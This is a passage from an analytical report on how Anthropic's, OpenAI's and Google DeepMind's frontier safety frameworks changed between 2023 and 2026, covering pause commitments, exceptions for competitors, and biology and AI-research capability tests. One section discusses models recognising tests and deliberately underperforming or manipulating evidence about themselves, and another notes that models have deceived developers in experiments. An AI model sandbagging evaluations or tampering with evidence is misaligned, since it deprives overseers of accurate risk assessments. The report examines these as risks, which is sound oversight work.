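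Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Staff now had to argue in a Capability Report that a model was far enough from each threshold. They had to map the likely routes to catastrophe, test versions of the model without safety training, show that a realistic attacker could not get much more capability out of the model than the tests had, and forecast how far it might improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

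This was stricter than the old rule in one respect. If staff could not make the case, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, even without evidence that it had. Anthropic expected this might apply for a substantial period to models not demonstrably close to the danger level. Soares had asked for a similar shift in the burden of proof, but for all further scaling.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests for improvements made after training from three months to six, because it had found that quarterly deadlines led its teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. It still required a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, but dropped the sixfold safety buffer because the science of testing was not advanced enough to justify such a precise figure.

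Anthropic's own estimates give a rough idea of how much further a model could advance between tests under the longer interval. If improvements after training amount to a factor of 3 a year, they amount to a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Under the old schedule, a model just short of both limits would have advanced by about 5.3 times since its last test, which is within a sixfold buffer, but under the new one it could have advanced by about 6.9 times. The extra three months may be worth the lost safety margin, but only if they lead to better tests that find dangers the quarterly ones would have missed.

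The safeguards also became less specific. RSP 2.0 replaces the minimum number of hours for expert red-teaming with a requirement to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to succeed consistently. The ASL-3 security standard, which had offered some protection against states, now excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic. The stated reason is that further testing should confirm the model would not meaningfully increase these programs' ability to do harm.

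Anthropic kept its commitment to pause training, but only if other measures were not enough. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Anthropic wrote that these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". The new version of the policy omits the 2023 promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause, and Anthropic did not list the removal in the changelog.

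On March 31, 2025, version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in groups. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons program, which fulfilled part of what critics in 2023 had called an IOU. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month in which Anthropic first activated ASL-3.

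### Whether the thresholds moved as models approached them

Readers disagreed about how much RSP 2.0 had weakened Anthropic's commitments. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic objected that employees would now design tests as they went along and that the chief executive would judge the results, despite a huge incentive to deploy. Another participant replied that the old policy had never fully specified any test, and that the chief executive could only approve or reject a case made by others.

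The reply is right about the tests, since the autonomy tasks in the 2023 appendix were a draft, but the critic has a point about who decides. The old policy required the board's approval to replace a test that had raised an alarm. Under the new one, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination", and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision before Anthropic goes ahead.

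RSP 2.0 also added checks. Anthropic promised to commission an outside review of its compliance with the policy's procedures about once a year, to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. But much of what Anthropic removed was numerical (half the tasks, three months, a sixfold buffer), and an outsider with access to the records could have checked it. An outsider who finds a Capability Report unconvincing cannot easily show that the company has broken a rule.

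OpenAI revised its framework on April 15, 2025, and the same objection came up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved autonomous replication to a list of "research categories", whose threat models it considered less mature. Within six months of each other, the two companies had decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive should no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

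*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported several reactions in Fortune. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be approaching them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see the framework updated but criticized OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the change on persuasion because that risk is hard to evaluate before release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

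The timing gives Bogen's worry some support. OpenAI wrote in the new framework that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could soon create meaningful risks of severe harm. It had already used the same phrase about its deep research tool, which without safeguards was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. But OpenAI kept the biological threshold, which its models were approaching. A model that gives novices such help still counts as "high" and needs safeguards before release. Bogen's worry therefore applies more to persuasion and replication than to biological weapons.

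If a model was rated "critical", OpenAI would still "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet the critical standard. In the self-improvement category, one sign of a critical model is that it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before it had to stop on the basis of that sign. The other sign, a superhuman AI research scientist, might come earlier but is harder to define.

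### The exceptions for competitors

The "extreme emergency" exception in the first RSP was very narrow and would not have covered losing ground to another company. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it. Anthropic would consult governments and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

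In RSP 2.0, an ordinary competitor could trigger the exception. Under a footnote to the rules on changing the policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. The footnote's justification is that Anthropic would then add little to the total danger. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what others already cause. Anthropic had rejected that argument when it defined its safety levels in 2023. RSP 2.0 still measures weapons risk against the online resources of 2023, so a rival's newer model could not affect whether Claude had crossed the weapons threshold, only how Anthropic responded.

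If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. ARC Evals' version had required a company to lobby before lowering its safeguards, while Anthropic could do both at the same time. Anthropic did not list the broader exception among the notable changes in its changelog.

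OpenAI added its exception in April 2025 with *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which states that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would do so only if it rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, assessed that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. This is tighter than Anthropic's clause in one way, since the rival must already have released a system, whereas Anthropic could act on a forecast.

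The security rule in Google DeepMind's version 3.0 has a similar effect, though the framework's rules for acceptable risk contain no such exception. The framework recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability, but Google DeepMind may judge a lower level adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities. Weak security can therefore be enough if every comparable model also has weak security.

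| Policy | Who decides | Evidence needed | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help stop it | Its reasons, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | The changed policy, before it takes effect, and the overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's; it must also press the US government to regulate |
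| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group, with oversight by a board committee | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and the adjustment does not meaningfully raise overall risk | That it is making an adjustment |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Google DeepMind | Its security matches or exceeds that of similar models | Nothing under the security rule itself |

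After 2023, none of these exceptions required an outside body to agree. To use one, a company had to judge its competitors' safeguards, which competitors have good reason to keep partly secret.

OpenAI's clause drew more public criticism than Anthropic's. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signaling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". Goldman and Kahn took the clause to mean that OpenAI might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned only a rival's "high-risk system" and did not specify whether it could also adjust its commitment to halt development at the critical level.

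Anthropic's earlier exception let it relax a strict standard if rivals were careless. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that exception with a rule that commits it to delaying a highly capable model, if necessary, only when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for their own safety.

### What remained of the pause

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund write that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle once RSP 2.0 included its exception. They add that many people still took the pause commitment to be binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused.

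The pause still applied in full when Anthropic was ahead of everyone else or when its closest rivals had equivalent safeguards. A pause does the most good in those situations because no careless competitor is about to build the same thing. If a company uses such an exception only when a rival really is racing ahead, it gives up the pauses that were least likely to work.

The effect of an exception for competitors depends heavily on whether companies use it honestly, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that alignment is hard, that tests catch the danger in time 70 percent of the time, and that the company stops for half of the alarms. In half of these cases, a rival is developing AI without safeguards, and stopping alone would prevent catastrophe only 20 percent of the time. In the other half, it would do so 60 percent of the time. Without an exception, the commitment prevents 14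 of every 100 catastrophes. If the company invokes an exception whenever it applies and never otherwise, the number falls to 10.5. If the company also invokes it in 40 percent of the cases where it does not apply, the number falls to 6.3. On these figures, legitimate uses of the exception reduce the number by 3.5, and mistaken or self-serving uses reduce it by a further 4.2.

Disclosure is the main protection against such uses. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to make a public statement before relaxing their safeguards, which would give a rival they had wrongly judged careless a chance to show its own. Anthropic would also have had to admit that its own models contributed to a serious risk, which a company would be reluctant to do without good cause. Google DeepMind could accept a rival's level of security without announcing it.

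## 2025 to early 2026: what happened when models approached the thresholds

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's article for TIME, called this the "first real test" of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had not found that the model crossed the capability threshold for weapons, but it could no longer show that the model was safely below it. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it might remove the new protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

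### What the biology tests measured

Most of Anthropic's biology tests were "rule-out" tests. If a model does badly enough on one, the company can conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but a good score doesn't prove that the model has it. Anthropic explained in the system card it published with the model that proof usually takes an experiment with human participants, which is much harder to run.

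Anthropic did run one such experiment, an "uplift trial" that measured how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25 percent for the control group, 42 percent for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent for the group with Claude Opus 4. Every participant made critical errors.

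Opus 4 had therefore raised scores by a factor of 2.53. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 and the start of significant additional risk at 5. The result was below the limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was reasonable with groups this small, since the factor would have been about 2.9 if the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25. The trial was also poorly suited to showing that a model was dangerous, because with the control group at 25 percent, even perfect plans would have raised scores only fourfold, less than the fivefold increase that marked significant additional risk.

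The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks that the model does alone | Below 50% rules out the ability; above 80% suggests the model has it | 83% on one task, 72% on the other |
| Virology questions with images | The expert average, 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
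| Designing DNA that assembles correctly and evades screening | Success at both for at least one pathogen | Never both at once |

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model for three days. They reported substantially more risk than before at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also found that the model made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. The RSP required Anthropic to treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise, which it could not do with this evidence.

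Anthropic was less cautious with Claude Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. Anthropic based its decision to use ASL-2 on the model's smaller effect in the uplift trial and on Deloitte's view that it was clearly less capable than Opus 4. One critic doubted that anyone understood the tests well enough to conclude that the smaller model didn't need the same caution.

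### The new safeguards and the late change to the security standard

Anthropic had started preparing after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, improved on some of the biology tests. Its main new safeguard, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block harmful ones. Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated example conversations of each type, and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

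The classifiers mainly guard against "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Making a weapon takes many steps over a long time, so an attacker would need repeated help, and a single leaked fact would matter much less. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, ran slower checks on past conversations, and planned to fix new weaknesses within days or weeks. Vetted users with legitimate scientific work could get exemptions.

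Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Employees now needed a second person's approval each time they accessed the weights. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems. A model's weights are very large, so a low enough limit would give staff time to notice a theft in progress.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the standard these controls had to meet. The previous version of the RSP excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the company had to guard against. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, excludes all "sophisticated" insiders. In a footnote, Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

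Anthropic called this a minor revision and argued that stolen weights were not a large part of the risk from amateur weapon makers. A critic replied that the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff, and that criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. The critic also suspected that Anthropic's security had not met the old standard when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. If so, the policy would have required interim measures or, if those were inadequate, a pause in training similar models. The critic acknowledged possible innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. Outsiders could not tell which was true because they did not know what security Anthropic had before May 14. Either way, Anthropic relaxed a condition for continuing about a week before it announced that it had met that condition.

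### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. On July 17, 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first OpenAI product rated "high" for biological risk, meaning it could give novices meaningful help with known threats.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said that the company did "not have definitive evidence" of this ability and was taking a precautionary approach. The agent had scored about the same on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities as o3, an earlier model without the high rating, so the new rating reflected a judgment about uncertainty more than a jump in scores. The scores could be too high as well as too low, since an agent that can search the web might find the answers there.

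OpenAI had less evidence from human participants than Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a human uplift trial at only one of seven companies, Anthropic. In August 2025, OpenAI gave its gpt-5-thinking model the same precautionary rating, again without definitive evidence. It released both models with the safeguards for the high level. Neither decision could have stopped development, because OpenAI's framework requires a stop only at the "critical" level.

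### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic described this situation as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be much clearer and had hoped to use them to persuade other companies and governments to act. While it was unsure about its own models, it had little evidence to persuade them with.

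Laboratory experiments seemed the best way to settle the question. In a small pilot in 2024, eight people with little experience tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign that Claude helped. But both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. Anthropic then helped fund a larger study through the industry body Frontier Model Forum, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio.

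*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial funded by the same two organizations. The research group Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in laboratory methods.

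The participants worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a substitute. The tasks were close to the "limit evals" Karnofsky had proposed, except that participants did the steps separately and did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

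Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with it and 55.3 percent without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Completion rates were also higher with AI at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models were worse at helping with DNA assembly, often suggesting incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups said YouTube had been more helpful than any single AI model.

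Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The upper end is just below the factor of 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable in its own trial, but Anthropic compared grades for written plans, not success rates in a laboratory.

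The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models used by people with little practice, but only weak evidence against a moderate effect. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two in five of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyze, though a determined attacker probably would have.

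Research conducted entirely on computers produced a more worrying result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours, and found that AI helped substantially. The two studies are compatible if AI is better at supplying knowledge than at teaching hands-on skills. A company deciding whether to release a model would still need to know whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of hands-on skill is the greater obstacle for an attacker.

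Before learning the laboratory results, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted on average that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish the core tasks. After they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect.

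But the results came too late for the models that had prompted the question. Participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, nine months after the release of Opus 4. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors noted that four new frontier models had come out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies typically release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it.

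The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check how well the quick tests predict real ability. Companies would release models in the meantime and tighten the safeguards if a trial found a problem. They would be accepting a higher risk for some months, which the author thought might be tolerable if misuse was unlikely and the company could still change the model's safeguards. This approach would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download. A stricter conditional pause would keep a model off the market until the trial was finished. For Opus 4, that would have meant a delay of about nine months, and by then Anthropic had released three newer models in the same line.

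### The threshold for automating AI research

Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research, which a model crosses when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In May 2025, Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 could not do this. The model solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult programming problems, below Anthropic's cutoff of half. It did much better than the previous model at some research tasks, such as speeding up a piece of machine-learning code by a factor of about 74, compared with 16, but worse on a newer set of research tasks. Every researcher in an internal survey agreed that Opus 4 could not do an entry-level researcher's job.

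One of the quick tests asked the model to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file. Opus 4 had already succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, above the 20 percent cutoff, and Anthropic stopped using the test to rule out the ability. As models pass more of these tests, the decision depends more on staff opinions. Staff know the job well, but they work for the company that wants to release the model, and they may disagree about what "fully automate" means.

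In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had said much the same about Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. A critic of the RSP had predicted in May 2025 that subjective requirements would ultimately depend on what two of the company's leaders considered reasonable.

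Anthropic again responded to doubt by doing more than its policy required. If a model crossed the threshold, the RSP required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The security was already in place, and Anthropic had practiced writing such a case in a pilot report on Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), which it finished in October and gave to METR for review. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised a similar report on sabotage risk for every clearly more capable frontier model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February. So a finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would have required a pause only if Anthropic could not make a convincing case.

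Some critics thought the safeguards for this threshold were too weak. A model that could do entry-level research would be valuable to any rival company or government that stole it, and ASL-3 was not meant to stop a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. One critic wanted the threshold to require ASL-4 security, which Anthropic reserved for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

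Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the threshold in version 3.0 of the RSP. The new one covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams" of researchers. For AI research, dramatic acceleration still meant two years of progress in one, as in RSP 2.0. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI itself improves, so a model that only doubled researchers' productivity would not count. A separate threshold covers models with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, so Anthropic still has to address that danger even if its models can't yet replace whole teams. But the new research threshold is much higher than the one Anthropic was struggling to rule out. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it and was not close to replacing the company's research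 scientists and engineers.

### Models that recognize tests

Rule-out tests, which companies use to justify continuing, also depend on the model performing as well as it can. If a model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly, the company will see a low score and may conclude that no further safeguards are necessary. A high score is harder to fake because the model has to do the task, so rule-out tests are the most exposed to this kind of deception.

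Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and gave this as a reason it could not guarantee it would control the risk of sabotage. It also warned that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment. Reviewers would then have to consider whether the model had tampered with the evidence about itself. A conditional pause is least reliable in that situation, because the model can influence whether the pause is triggered.

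### Retroactive commitments

Some people concluded that the conditions for a pause had already been met, and that companies had just not written them down in time. They proposed "retroactive" if-then commitments, in which companies would ask what they would have promised a few years earlier and act as if they had promised it. Someone in 2020 might have agreed to stop if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things in experiments. On this view, companies should pause until safety researchers at least agree on which safeguards are necessary and companies have put them in place. Some borderline cases would not change this, because a pause is meant to respond to possible danger before anyone is certain.

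The proposal addresses a real weakness in setting thresholds years in advance. People don't yet know what they will have to give up to keep to a threshold, and once they do, they can find reasons to abandon it. But the early thresholds may have been badly chosen. Anthropic said in 2024 that the autonomous abilities in its first policy did not warrant ASL-3 after all, and later found that even its revised thresholds were hard to apply. A model can also deceive people in a contrived experiment without being able to do much harm. And anyone who now invents a promise for 2020 already knows what models can do, so they can easily choose a condition that models have met.

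It is fairer to judge companies by the promises they published. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. By May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for the next level but still planned to describe most of the safeguards "in a future update". If Opus 4 counted as an ASL-3 model, the 2023 policy, read strictly, would probably have required Anthropic to pause until it had done that work. Anthropic may have had good reasons to revise the policy, but the revisions removed the condition most likely to have caused a delay.

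### Why doubt did not lead to a pause

Both companies followed their policies when they added safeguards and went ahead. Under RSP 2.2, doubt about a model could stop training only if the next safeguards were not ready, and Anthropic had prepared the ASL-3 safeguards in advance. It later described their cost to the company as reasonable. The prospect of a delay may have helped, since Anthropic says the RSP pushed it to build better classifiers.

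The same rule would be far more demanding at the next level. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that one company alone might find it impossible to put the safeguards for higher levels in place. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that describes the strictest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". If Anthropic could not show that a future model was below a threshold requiring such safeguards, it could have to stop training for years because of that doubt alone. It would then have to ask its rivals to stop too, using test results that had not convinced even its own staff that the model was dangerous.

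## February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its unilateral pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its promise to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces that commitment with recommendations for every frontier developer, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

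According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version. He had proposed conditional pauses in 2023 as a compromise that skeptics could accept. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, he wrote that he expected some people to be upset. He said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. But he acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Early readers had good reason to think so, because until October 2024 the policy's only exception for other developers' behavior covered emergencies such as a reckless rogue state.

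### Why Anthropic changed the promise

Anthropic published its assessment of the old policy on the same day. It counted the ASL-3 safeguards as a success. It also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and with helping to shape early AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The policy had done much less to bring about joint action. Anthropic wrote that policymakers had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States. The company's ambiguous test results had not helped, and it still doubted that one company alone could build the strictest safeguards. Anthropic considered defining those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

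Anthropic justified the new policy mainly by pointing to a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument justifies dropping the promise only if a lone pause would have those effects. Anthropic withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up, a situation it wrote "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

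According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also withdrew the commitment because the company hoped to report dangers more candidly if reporting one did not automatically oblige it to pause. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared a model to be above a high threshold, it would have to pay for very costly safeguards or stop. This gave it an incentive not to make that declaration, and the public could get a misleading picture of the risk.

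### Separate plans for Anthropic and the industry

Version 3.0 lists four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic describes what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

Anthropic's plan for itself and its recommendation for the industry are similar for weapons that people with basic technical training could make. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it expects to meet its recommendation. For new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, it promises to extend protections of similar strength to more uses. It recommends stricter protections for the industry, under which even well-funded teams of experts should be unlikely to get past the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. For models with opportunities to commit serious sabotage, Anthropic promises mainly to report on their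 abilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk. Radiological and nuclear weapons no longer appear in the policy, and Williams and Freund note that it contains no explanation for the change.

The plans are furthest apart for automated AI research. Version 2.2 had two thresholds here, and version 3.0 keeps only the higher one.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0, Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0, recommendation for all developers |
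|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An entry-level researcher's job; separately, two years of AI progress in one | Two years of AI progress in one | Two years of AI progress in one |
| Protection against theft | ASL-3 at the lower threshold, ASL-4 at the higher | Existing ASL-3 protections, plus research into much stronger security | Roughly RAND's Security Level 4, meant to stop theft by states |
| Risk from the model's own goals | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | Regular alignment assessments, with the findings in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |
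| If the safeguards are not ready | Equivalent interim measures or a pause, unless Anthropic uses its competitor exception | No delay, except in two competitive situations | The developer cannot make the required argument |

Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of work it will do. It will keep central records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by employees or models, which it calls "eyes on everything". It will also build an internal method that finds jailbreaks better than the outsiders it pays through its bug bounty programs. These measures may reduce the risk a great deal, but Anthropic does not promise that they will reduce it enough.

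The recommendation, by contrast, describes the result a developer should achieve. No user, even one backed by a leading state, should become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The same applies to malicious insiders, and the policy explicitly includes the chief executive among the people a company must restrain. The developer should also show that its models do not have dangerous goals or, for some other reason, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It must account for the possibility that the models have manipulated the evidence.

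An agreement among developers would make the recommended security cheaper. Under the recommendation, a company must protect its weights from the strongest plausible attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies and countries in the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another.

Suppose a new Claude model doubles the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic's security can stop criminals but not states. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to pause unless it took interim measures that gave the same assurance as ASL-4 or invoked its exception. Under version 3.0, it can continue and explain in a Risk Report that it does not meet its own recommendation. It has to delay only if its competitors' situation matches one of the conditions in an appendix.

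### When Anthropic still promises to delay

That appendix, Appendix A, covers three situations. Anthropic promises a delay in two of them.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do | Is delay promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
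| Rivals have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as Anthropic can tell | Yes, until Anthropic does so |
| "General upleveling" | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

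"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, so a model that could help experts design a new pathogen but could not greatly speed up research would not trigger either promise to delay.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead commits it to what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, but the promise does not cover every lead. If a rival is three months behind, the rival will "soon" have a similar model, and Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the promise does not apply. If the lead is longer, Anthropic has promised to delay only until it thinks the lead is no longer significant, whether or not it has solved the safety problem.

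Anthropic's promise to delay when its rivals are all careful requires evidence about every one of them. If four competitors have highly capable models and Anthropic is 90 percent sure that each can make a strong safety case, the chance that all four can is only 66 percent, assuming the judgments are independent. To be 90 percent sure of the whole group, Anthropic would have to be about 97 percent sure of each company. If even one competitor is careless, the promise doesn't apply. Even if all of them are careful, Anthropic has to delay only if its own protections are weaker than theirs, which is a strange position for a company that expects to lead the industry in safety.

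Version 3.0 does not commit Anthropic to a delay when a careless rival is close behind, or when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are. Version 2.2 also had an exception for a race with a careless rival, but it applied only if Anthropic had grounds to think a rival was dangerous. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may continue unless it has strong evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are safe. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

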